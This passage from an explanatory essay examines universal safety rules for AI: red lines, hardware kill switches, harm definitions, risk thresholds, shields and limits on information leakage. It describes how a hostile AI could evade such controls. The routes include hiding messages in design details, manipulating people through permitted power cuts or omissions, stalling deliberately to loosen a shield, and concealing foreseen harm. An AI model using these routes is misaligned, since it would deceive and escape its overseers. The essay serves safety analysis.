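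None of these red lines protects the dialysis patient, because the grid's AI can cut power to the district without copying itself, hacking anything or using a forbidden channel.

Red lines have nevertheless attracted more political support than any other universal rule. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is backed by more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign deliberately does not endorse specific lines. Its examples include bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons and on using AI for mass surveillance, but these limit what people do with AI, and a gatekeeper can enforce only limits on what the AI itself does.

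Some of the red lines people want most are also the hardest to formalise, such as those on large-scale manipulation and children's safety. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes both as a critical priority. Its publisher, The Future Society, helped organise the campaign for red lines.

Governments do not seem close to an agreement. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI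 risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). That timetable would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline, so any universal rule will probably apply at first only to developers who choose to follow it and in countries that require it.

### Limits built into the hardware

A developer's rules do little good if a thief can run the AI without them on other computers. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building some of the rules into the computers. It uses the term *provably compliant hardware* for hardware that provably meets a formal specification. For example, a chip could run only programs that come with a proof of their safety.

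Such a chip could also limit when and where an AI runs. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an AI with an expiry date, which the chip checks against a secure clock, and a geofenced AI, which runs only when the chip's GPS receiver shows that it is in a permitted area. They also describe chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them has a kill switch, because cutting off the supply soon stops every AI that depends on it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory.

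With all three limits, the chip's rule is short:

run only if the date is before expiry, the location is permitted and the token is valid

This rule is easy to state for any deployment because it does not refer to human values or even to what the AI is doing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists such hardware among the tasks that could be useful soon because they do not need complex specifications.

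The rule is difficult to enforce in hardware. A false radio signal can fool a GPS receiver, and attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using several sensors that check each other, and chips that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. They note that an attacker could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable a system. Ideally, a device would be proven to detect every physically possible attack, but they present this as a problem for future research. Ordinary chips would not enforce the rule at all, so Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for powerful hardware.

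Even perfect hardware would limit only where and for how long an AI could do harm. Switching off an AI does not recall a virus it has already released, and switching off an AI that runs the power grid does not by itself restore power to a dialysis patient.

Dalrymple's version of expiry changes the AI's incentives instead. The AI's score includes nothing that happens after a *shutdown timer* runs out, so the AI gains nothing by persuading people to extend the timer or by getting around it. But it also has no incentive to leave the world in a good state. An AI running a power grid whose timer runs out at midnight might empty every battery and reservoir by then, unless another rule requires it to leave reserves for the morning.

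### Forbidding harm

Another option is a general rule against harming people, which would protect the dialysis patient. The obstacle is that the verifier needs a formal definition of harm, and philosophers have argued about the definition for a long time. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer one. They assign a number, or utility, to how good each outcome is for a person, and they also choose a default utility, *d*. Roughly, an action harms the person if:

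1. the utility of the actual outcome is less than *d*; and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The word "caused" matters here. In one of their examples, a military drone finds two camps close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp, and the refugees die. They would also have died if the drone had done nothing, so comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Dalrymple's sample specification would miss these deaths too, because it counts only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

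Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some actual facts to be held fixed. The rebels never killed the refugees, because the drone killed them first. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them, the refugees would have survived without the bombing. So the bombing caused their deaths and can count as harm under this definition.

The default utility is harder to settle. In another example, a hospital uses an AI that reads brain scans more accurately than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says the hospital harmed the patient, because a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the AI was the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they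 consider it an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit.

That is reasonable in a philosophical analysis, but a verifier cannot start until someone has chosen the default, and the choice could decide whether the dialysis patient is safe. A blackout that kills the patient counts as harm if the default is a working power supply, but it might not if the default is only the service promised by an electricity contract that allows blackouts.

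The second condition is also disputed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that it counts too many actions as harmful, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They object in particular to the freedom to choose which facts to hold fixed, which can make harmless actions count as harm. For a safety rule, blocking harmless plans is a better mistake than approving harmful ones.

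Engineers might avoid the philosophical problem of defining harm by measuring something simpler. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that such a measure can track harm closely in normal conditions but stop tracking it once an AI optimises for it. For example, if a rule limited hospital admissions, a plan could satisfy it by blocking the road to the hospital.

Even a good definition of harm to individuals could miss a collective catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take back control. If everyone stayed healthy and comfortable, each person's utility might never fall below the default.

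### Which catastrophes each rule would exclude

The table below assumes that the world model is sound and the hardware works, so it compares only what the rules cover. The behavioural and physical limits have the most gaps, but engineers have the best chance of proving compliance with them without a detailed model of society.

| Universal rule | Engineered pandemic | AI escapes human control | Long blackout | Mass manipulation | Gradual loss of human control |
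|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes, if severe enough to count | Only if someone can define it | Only during the period covered |
| No crossing of boundaries | Yes | Partly: covers attacks on people and break-ins | No, if the AI only withholds power | No | No |
| Limited divergence, agnostic about people | Yes, unless it was coming anyway | Yes | Yes, unless it was coming anyway | Probably, given a good measure of divergence | Partly: each step may be small |
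| Red lines for behaviour | Partly: help with weapons is hard to define | Partly: covers self-copying and hacking | Only if hacking causes it | Partly: covers posing as a human | No |
| Geofencing, expiry and kill switches | No | Yes, on compliant hardware | No | No | Partly: people can still switch the AI off |
| No harm to anyone | Yes | Only if it leads to harm that the model includes | Yes | Depends on the default | No, if everyone stays above the default |

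## How strict the universal rules should be

Most universal rules leave open how much risk to tolerate. If a rule against blackouts blocks every plan with even a one in a billion chance of causing one, the grid operator loses many useful plans. If it allows a one in a hundred chance, the gatekeeper will approve dangerous plans.

When refusing a plan is safe, a simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose a plan brings a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing harm that costs *L*. The expected harm exceeds the benefit when *p* × *L* > *B*, so the gatekeeper should block the plan when:

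*p* > *B*/*L*

A dispatch plan that saves £10,000 and might cause a £1 billion blackout should pass only if the chance of the blackout is below one in 100,000. A DNA order worth £1,000 that might cause a £10 trillion pandemic should pass only if the chance of the pandemic is below one in 10 billion. A single threshold for both would be far too strict for the grid or far too loose for the laboratory.

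This calculation also ignores that the people who would suffer the harm often get none of the benefit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that collective deliberation should ideally settle how much risk is acceptable. The answer could be a *societal risk curve*, which limits how often harms of each size may happen. For example, a country might accept a blackout that affects 10,000 homes once a year, but one that affects a million homes only once a century.

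### Paralysis and lock-in

Someone who is unsure which safety specification is right might demand that a plan satisfy all the plausible ones. For candidate specifications φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the gatekeeper would approve a plan π only if:

for every *i*, P(π violates φᵢ) ≤ ε

This lets any single candidate block a plan. If 50 candidates each independently reject a tenth of all plans, only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of plans pass. A capable AI could still find some of these, but they may be the trivial ones. The commenter on Skalse's announcement predicted this paralysis.

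The commenter's alternative prediction was a world locked into the least harmful path. This becomes a danger when the AI must minimize risk. Anything unpredictable adds risk, including people's future choices, so the safest plan for a power grid might fix everyone's electricity use on a permanent schedule. The commenter stressed that this path would not be a utopia, because the specifications describe only what is safe, not what people want.

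Dalrymple, the defender in that exchange, thought inaction was the more likely failure and that lock-in would happen only if the designers handled causality or decision theory badly. Dalrymple offered three safeguards against lock-in, and the commenter objected to each.

The first safeguard is a threshold, such as one catastrophic event per millennium. Once a plan is below the threshold, the AI gains nothing by making the world still more predictable. The commenter replied that most ways of staying below such a threshold might still be highly undesirable. The permanent electricity schedule, for example, would pass. A threshold is an improvement because it removes the pressure towards lock-in, but an AI whose goals favour lock-in can still propose it.

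The second is a penalty on needless certainty. It measures how far the outcomes depart from those in worlds where the AI's goal came about anyway:

penalty(π) = D(P(outcomes | AI carries out π) ‖ P(outcomes | goal met))

Suppose D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and some fact is true in half of the worlds where the goal is met. The penalty for a plan that makes this fact certain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. For a plan that fixes 20 independent facts of this kind, the penalty is 20 bits, so the penalty for locking in a whole society would be very large.

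The commenter called this a "two-edged sword", because people want some facts to be highly likely even though the specification doesn't mention them. Suppose the district with the dialysis patients keeps its power in half of the worlds where the grid meets its target. A plan that guarantees the district's power and a plan that guarantees a blackout there then get the same one-bit penalty. The commenter doubted that reducing any one simple quantity makes an AI safe, except perhaps when the reduction is so extreme that the AI does nothing useful.

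The third safeguard, proposed as a fail-safe, limits how far into the future the AI's objectives extend, much like the shutdown timer. An AI whose objectives don't extend to next year has no reason to fix next year's electricity use. The commenter asked whether this also removes any guarantee about what happens after the limit. It does, unless another rule provides one, for example by requiring that people can reverse whatever the AI did.

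Rules that block every plan seem much better than rules that are too weak. Engineers will notice the problem within a day, and nobody is hurt if a safe fallback exists. The danger is that a company that has paid for an idle AI will want to loosen the rules until some plans pass, and the first plans to pass may do so because the rules have become too weak.

### A cautious bound on harm

Every threshold requires an estimate of the risk, and experts may disagree about how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory of the world. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member with the correct theory may lose. If it always follows its most worried member, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with an implausible theory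 can veto everything. As a compromise, the paper proposes following the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

The method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it using the data *D*. The updated probability is the *posterior*. It then ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps theory *i* if:

posterior of *i* ≥ α × (posterior of *i* + posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

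Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how easily the method discards theories. If *I* is the set of theories it keeps, the estimate of harm from an action *x* is:

maximum over *i* in *I* of P(harm | *x*, theory *i*, *D*)

Suppose engineers have four theories about how a hot power line behaves, and a dispatch plan would load the line heavily.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the plan causes a blackout |
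|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.2, the method keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 0.05. With α = 0.08 it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 0.40. With α = 0.04 it keeps all four, and the estimate is 0.90. The posterior-weighted average over the theories is about 0.10, so setting α too high can give an estimate that is less cautious than the average.

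Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory has prior probability *q* and α < δ × *q*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk for any action. The proof does not assume that observations are independent, which matters because an AI's own actions affect what it sees next.

They tested the method on a simple gambling game, an "exploding bandit". The player has 10 levers and up to 25 turns. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines each lever's average reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories, and the player initially considers them equally likely. If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. This imitates situations in which an AI's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Before each turn, a guardrail rejects every lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold *C*.

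The results over 10,000 games show how hard it is to choose the right strictness. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few levers, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

The guarantee holds only when α is set very cautiously. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above 1/1,024, the proof gives no assurance. A realistic world model would have far more than 1,024 theories, which would require an even lower α and make paralysis more likely. Bengio and colleagues list controlling excessive caution as their first open problem, and suggest that the AI could learn which actions are harmless from a mentor's demonstrations.

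Risk also builds up over the turns, as it does over a year of dispatch plans. One guardrail was given the true theory, so its estimates were perfect, but with *C* = 0.1 the player still died often. A 10% risk on every turn gives about a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 turns.

Two weaknesses would matter more outside a game. The first is that a large α did well on average because it overestimated the risk of safer levers, even though it usually underestimated the risk of levers with a true risk of 50%. The second is that the true theory must be among the candidates. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other. Similarly, if no candidate interpretation of "harm" includes a death at home during a power cut, using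 the most cautious interpretation does not protect the dialysis patient.

Bengio's group has since changed what the guardrail measures. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), it compares the risk of releasing an AI's answer with the risk of withholding it:

excess = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), or zero if this is negative

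The logit of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), also called the log-odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold. This should block the AI less often than a limit on total risk, because it doesn't count dangers that exist anyway. But log-odds exaggerate changes in small risks. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% gives an excess of 0.69, while raising one from 10% to 11% gives only 0.11, although it adds ten times as much probability of harm. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first and allow the second.

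The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is unsafe need a separate analysis. The grid after a storm is one such case. They also add a second limit for the whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to a serious risk, but they leave open how to divide the total between answers. The designers must still choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio and colleagues write that choosing a definition that holds up when an AI optimises against it would "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

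Another risk is that the predictor behind the guardrail is itself dangerous and hides the harm it foresees. The 2026 paper argues that training will rarely produce such a predictor. To steer 100 users of a mental-health chatbot towards serious harm, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. A single flaw in a neural network could cause all 10,000 misjudgments, so they may not be independent, but the paper offers the calculation only as an illustration and its theorem does not assume independence.

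### Shields that veto risky actions

A *shield* is a program that checks each action an AI chooses and replaces any that are too dangerous. It needs a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. Early shields blocked every action that could ever lead to a forbidden state, however unlikely, which can rule out nearly every action in a world with any randomness.

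Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a looser version. The risk of an action is the chance of reaching a forbidden state if the AI takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows action *a* if:

δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk of the safest available action

With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one and still pass, and with δ = 0, everything passes. The safest action always passes, so this shield always leaves the AI at least one action.

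Jansen and colleagues tried the shield on an AI learning to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the AI won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts, the shield raised the figure only from 1% to 7%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the AI never won. The shield looked ten steps ahead, too few to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player.

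When the AI stopped making progress, the shield loosened until progress resumed. This is reasonable for an AI that is only learning a game, but a universal rule should not work this way because an AI could deliberately stall to gain more freedom.

A bigger problem is that the shield evaluates each action as if the AI will be careful afterwards. Suppose the safest course always carries a 1% risk, and every hour the AI can save money by taking an extra 0.5% risk. The shield calculates a total risk of about 1.5% for each choice, which it allows when δ = 0.5. After 100 such choices, the actual total is about 40%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields of this kind don't guarantee any particular level of safety.

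An ideal shield would make every AI safe and never interfere with an AI that was already safe. A shield can do both if the permitted risk is zero. They also prove that for any permitted risk strictly between zero and one, there are situations where no shield can do both.

A small example is enough to prove this. Suppose a grid will face either a storm or a heatwave, each with probability 0.5. In either case, the AI can choose a safe plan or a reckless one that certainly causes a blackout, and the rule allows a blackout probability of at most 0.5. An AI that would choose the reckless plan only in a storm obeys the rule, as does one that would choose it only in a heatwave, but an AI that would choose it in both cases breaks the rule.

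When a storm comes and the AI proposes the reckless plan, the shield has no way to check what the AI would have done in a heatwave. If it blocks the plan, it may be interfering with an AI that obeys the rule. If it allows the plan, it must block reckless plans in heatwaves to stay safe, and then it interferes with an AI that is reckless only in heatwaves.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the AI would have been as safe as possible in the situations that didn't occur, and blocks it only once it has used up the permitted risk. This never interferes with a safe AI, but it can let an unsafe one through. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those situations. It is always safe, but in their experiments it allowed only what the old zero-risk shields allowed. *Saturated* shields fall between these two. They are safe, but would become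 unsafe if they allowed anything more. In the example, one saturated shield allows recklessness only in storms and another only in heatwaves.

So somebody has to decide in advance how to allocate the permitted risk. For a universal rule, this decision is as much political as technical, because storms and heatwaves may harm different people. A pessimistic shield would avoid the decision but would also block many useful plans.

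Heck and colleagues also build shields that become less strict with experience. The shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices it had blocked, provided the enlarged set is still safe as a whole, and uses the new set in the next run. It must wait until the run ends because a shield that updated itself during a run could allow unsafe behaviour, even though each version of it was safe.

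Other recent shields handle the limit differently. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the remaining risk allowance as part of the state and lets the AI choose how to divide it among the situations that might come next. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a fixed risk limit for the next few steps. If no action meets it, the shield allows only actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one. This fallback would suit a grid in a storm, but the shield doesn't count risks the AI has already taken, so they can still accumulate.

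Researchers are also trying to build shields for settings without an exact model. *ProSh* (2025) learns to estimate the risk, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a neural network to predict when an AI agent built on a language model is heading for danger. These shields are easier to apply to a general-purpose AI, but a clever agent might find actions that the network wrongly classifies as safe.

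### A safeguard that pilots leave switched on

The F-16 fighter has had something similar to a shield since 2014. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, perhaps because they lost consciousness in a tight turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It has saved more than ten pilots and their aircraft.

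Its designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and a needless climb during an attack could expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots who experienced many nuisance activations would also switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up.

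The same could happen to universal rules for AI. Operators who see a gatekeeper block harmless plans every day will look for ways around it, so a slightly looser rule may prevent more harm. The comparison is imperfect, because an F-16 can usually still recover a second or two before impact, while nobody can recall a virus after its release. The pilot also wants the system to work, whereas a hostile AI would search for situations in which it fails.

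### How strict a DNA synthesiser should be

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. People who agree that such machines need strict rules disagree about which rule could work.

Ammann's rule in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is to refuse any sequence that could help a virus enter human cells. Because this would also block some gene therapies and other medicines, Ammann suggests using it only as a first filter. Scientists would flag every risky fragment, including those that someone could assemble with ordinary laboratory equipment, and develop antibodies that neutralise the resulting proteins. The machine would then make a sequence only if:

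it cannot help anything enter a human cell, or an antibody against it exists

A gene therapy could go ahead under this looser rule. But the rule keeps people safe only if someone detects an outbreak quickly and hospitals can make enough of the antibody. Ammann includes both in the plan, with large-scale genetic monitoring and production of antibodies where patients receive care, but the public health system this requires doesn't exist yet. The strict rule requires only a good model of cell entry and a machine that obeys it.

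Even the strict rule can let dangerous viruses through. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included only the surface proteins would miss these viruses. A virus that destroyed the world's wheat would also pass, because it never enters a human cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, considers the whole project far beyond current science. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists haven't identified about 40% of human RNA, they recently discovered self-assembling structures in the gut whose function is unknown, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only replaces this problem with that of showing that the model matches reality,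 and that the time would be better spent studying specific threats directly.

This is a strong objection to any rule that requires predicting everything a sequence will do in the body. It is weaker against Ammann's rule, which covers only cell entry and can reject a sequence whenever the answer is uncertain. However, refusing under uncertainty is safe only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and the gut discovery shows that biology contains things nobody had thought to include.

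Omohundro's alternative is a whitelist, which lets the machine make only approved sequences. This largely avoids the problem of unknown biology. The verifier only has to compare two strings of letters, and experts can approve sequences that laboratories have handled safely for years, even if they don't know everything about how those sequences work.

The whitelist would have to consist of fairly long sequences. There are only 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten DNA letters, and if the list included them all, a chemist with enough time could join them into any DNA sequence. The main drawback of a whitelist is that it blocks everything new, and researchers often buy a synthesiser to make something new.

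For most laboratories, a rule that permits only listed sequences seems worth the delay it causes. A researcher who wants a new sequence could apply to have it added to the list, and a wait of a few weeks does little damage compared with even a tiny chance of a pandemic. The same kind of rule would be useless for a power grid, which needs a new plan every five minutes.

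## Harm through influence on people

A list of approved DNA sequences can work because experts judge each sequence once, and the judgment holds for every customer. Nobody could write a similar list for everything an AI might say, because the same sentence can inform one person and mislead another. People also often want to have their minds changed, so a rule about influence has to permit the influence they would welcome and forbid influence that misleads or harms them.

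Suppose the grid operator lets its AI text households on a cold evening, asking them to use less power. People may want to know that using less between five and seven will help prevent a blackout. But a false threat to cut off their street might save more power. A rule that every statement must be true would forbid the threat, but true statements can also mislead. The AI could tell everyone that the hospital is short of power without mentioning that the shortage will end in ten minutes. Even an honest request to switch things off could lead the dialysis patient to turn off the dialysis machine.

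A rule that separates good messages from bad ones would have to define what each person has good reason to believe, and which ways of changing their mind that person would accept on reflection. Those definitions would be a large part of a full account of human values. Engineers can write a rule about overloaded power lines without any of them, which is why manipulation is the hardest test of whether a specification can cover every harm.

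One shortcut would be to use a neural network that recognises manipulation as the rule. This rule would be at Level 4 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and would share that level's weakness, because a capable AI could search for manipulative messages that the network fails to detect.

Rules that protect boundaries around people don't solve this problem either. One supporter of such rules would accept an advertisement that affects people's decisions the way ordinary human contact does, but would count it as a violation if it is a stimulus unlike anything people have met before. The supporter concedes that ordinary advertising is already fairly bad, calls this a weak point of the whole concept, and suggests an extra rule that bars very capable autonomous systems from communicating with people at all.

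### Influence only through agreed goals

Dalrymple defended a similar rule in the discussion of Skalse's announcement. Dalrymple argued that until someone solves ambitious value alignment, very capable systems should affect people's minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on beforehand. For example, an AI could keep the electricity running even if this made people calmer, but it could not write to them to calm them down. The rule excludes general-purpose chatbots at this level of ability, but Dalrymple thought that narrow deployments could still produce world-changing economic growth.

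Joe Collman, the critic in this exchange, had also predicted that a cautious specification would lead to paralysis. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, he answers that under Dalrymple's rule a malicious superintelligence "can only manipulate your mind indirectly", which is less assurance than "guaranteed safe" suggests. For example, many dispatch plans might meet the grid's target on a winter evening, and a hostile AI could keep choosing the ones that cause brief, permitted power cuts in certain towns in the weeks before an election. Voters would blame the government, even though the AI never sent anyone a message.

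Dalrymple had raised a related danger, that a malicious system could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that meets the specification. The proposed remedy was to penalise the system during training for producing complicated designs and for favouring some designs over equally complex ones. Dalrymple expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. The experiment would follow the example of research on "sleeper agents", in which researchers deliberately train an AI to hide bad behaviour and then test whether safety methods remove it.

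Collman objected that hidden messages are only one way to manipulate people. An AI can also manipulate them by leaving something out, which doesn't make a design more complicated. Collman agreed that manipulating people without adding complexity must be very hard, but expected such systems to be able to do many very hard things. An experiment could show only that nobody had yet found a way around the penalties.

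Collman is right that none of this is a guarantee, but Dalrymple's rule would still remove the most dangerous channel of influence, conversation. An AI that talks to someone can adjust each sentence to their response, while an AI that can act only through power cuts has to work slowly and with little feedback about any one person.

Dalrymple has since become less worried about conversations with AI. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, largely because recent models seem to have absorbed something true about goodness. Dalrymple also encourages listeners to have long, curious conversations with these models, but says the evidence for their goodness is too personal to pass on to anyone else. That evidence is a reason to trust particular AI systems, but a verifier can't check it.

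### Arguments that only describe

The second exchange was about AI-driven propaganda so widespread that it leaves everyone effectively insane. A commenter on Dalrymple's summary of the Open Agency Architecture asked how anyone could tell whether an AI's argument was leading people to a wrong conclusion without first specifying human values or solving *metaphilosophy*, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and when it is correct.

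Dalrymple replied that the system would submit a controller, which is a much smaller neural network, and an argument that the controller satisfies the specification in the modelled world. That claim is purely descriptive, and a program can check it without being open to persuasion. The system would never submit arguments about what is right or desirable. People would argue about what is desirable earlier, while drafting the specification, and any AI that helped them would be no smarter than a human.

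This is a good answer to the worry that the AI will talk its overseers into approving a bad plan, but it does less to protect everyone else. A proof can be entirely descriptive even if the controller it describes sends propaganda to millions of people. To prevent that, Dalrymple relies on the penalty for diverging from the status quo and a world model that is agnostic about human behaviour, and accepts that someone could deliberately remove this safeguard. The drafting stage is also vulnerable, because an assistant with only human abilities can still mislead people as well as a skilled human can.

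### A model of human psychology

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* focuses on AI that can do more than help criminals cause large-scale harm, but cannot yet discover and exploit new physics by pure computation. Ammann writes that such systems may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology.

A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, thought this was a great example of something GS AI would fail to handle. The commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if the real proposal was to use such systems only on tasks with provably correct and unique solutions.

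The first question is difficult because both obvious models fail. A model that allows people to respond to a message in any way is sound, but no message could pass, since the model allows every message to cause a disaster. A model detailed enough to show that a message is harmless would have to predict how people respond to language, and a hostile AI with access to it could use it to find the messages that influence people most effectively. Ammann's over-approximation for viruses avoids this problem because a virus has to enter a cell, and biologists can at least try to list the ways it could do so, whereas nobody has a similar list of the ways a message can affect the mind.

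Another reader found that Ammann's essay implied an answer, which was to assume that people are psychologically safe from any attack that uses fewer than *N* bits of information. Under this assumption, the operator doesn't need a theory of persuasion and only has to limit how much information the AI can choose to send. Ammann had already described a way to do that.

### One correct answer

Ammann's method is to prove that a solution is *unique* as well as correct. For a plan π and a specification φ, the proof has to establish two things:

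1. π satisfies φ; and
2. every plan that satisfies φ is identical to π.

The AI then has two options, to give the answer or to decline. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, however intelligent the AI is. If *M* different solutions are valid, choosing among them can carry up to log₂(*M*) bits, and over many uses the bits add up:

| Valid solutions | Most information per use | Most information in 10,000 uses |
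|---|---|---|
| 1, which the AI can give or withhold | 1 bit | 10,000 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 100,000 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 200,000 bits |

(The last two rows leave out the option to decline, which adds almost nothing when *M* is large.)

Ten thousand bits is 1,250 bytes, or roughly 200 words of ordinary text. Power grid plans that give each of 200 stations a 16-bit number can carry up to 42 megabytes a year. If every plan were provably unique, the limit would fall to 105,120 bits a year, or about 13 kilobytes.

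Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so the people who write the specification have to add tiebreakers. In the interview, Dalrymple gives the example of a mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. To leave the AI no room to engrave a message on it, the specification would also require the smoothest possible shape, then the most uniform curvature, and so on down a ranked list of perhaps 50 criteria that nobody otherwise cares about. Even if each criterion only halved the remaining designs, 50 criteria would narrow about 10¹⁵ designs to one.

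However, the proof becomes much harder. The verifier can show that a plan is safe by examining only that plan, but it has to rule out every other plan to show that this one is the only best plan.

Requiring a unique answer also doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal. Suppose the specification requires the text message that will reduce demand the most, with enough tiebreakers to leave only one. That message may well be the most frightening one the rules allow, and the AI would have to send it or send nothing. The specification can therefore still require manipulation, even though the proof stops the AI from adding any of its own.

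A task has a unique answer when people can define "best" completely and prove that nothing is better. Many calculations qualify, as do yes-or-no questions and some problems in scheduling, engineering design and the control of infrastructure. Advice, teaching, journalism and negotiation don't have unique answers. Most software doesn't either, because many different programs can do the same job. The specification could require the shortest one, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program would work.

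Dalrymple also addressed the commenter's question about economic value on The Cognitive Revolution, estimating that tasks for which people could write such specifications generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. This is a guess rather than a study result, and it includes any task for which specifications could in principle be written, given enough time. Dalrymple describes the restriction to such tasks as severe.

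### When several answers are valid

Some differences between solutions don't matter, and the operator can remove them. For example, a plan could list the 200 power stations in any order, and the order could carry about 1,245 bits of information. If the specification requires alphabetical order, the order carries none. Dalrymple also suggests keeping the solution inside the secure system and letting the operator ask only for the next action, so nobody sees the irrelevant details.

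Where real choices remain, Ammann would accept a limit on the *entropy* of the AI's choice in place of uniqueness. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If the AI picks solution *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

On average, a choice cannot carry more information than its entropy. If the AI is equally likely to pick any of 1,024 plans, the entropy is 10 bits. If it provably picks the same plan 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others, the entropy is only about 0.18 bits. A limit on entropy is a weaker guarantee than uniqueness, because a single unusual choice can still carry much more information than the average.

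Dalrymple has sketched another version in which trusted random numbers from outside drive the choice. If the AI has to pick evenly from all 1,024 plans, the choice is completely unpredictable but the AI controls none of it, so it can't send a message. It can convey information only by departing from even selection. If it picks evenly among only 256 of the plans, the departure is log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits, which is the most it could convey.

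Dalrymple had not worked out all the details. Another participant expected the amount of computation to become very large as the permitted leak approached zero. A leak of one bit per sentence would still give the AI 1,000 bits over 1,000 sentences, so the method might rule out smuggling a gigabyte but not a short message.

### How many bits are safe

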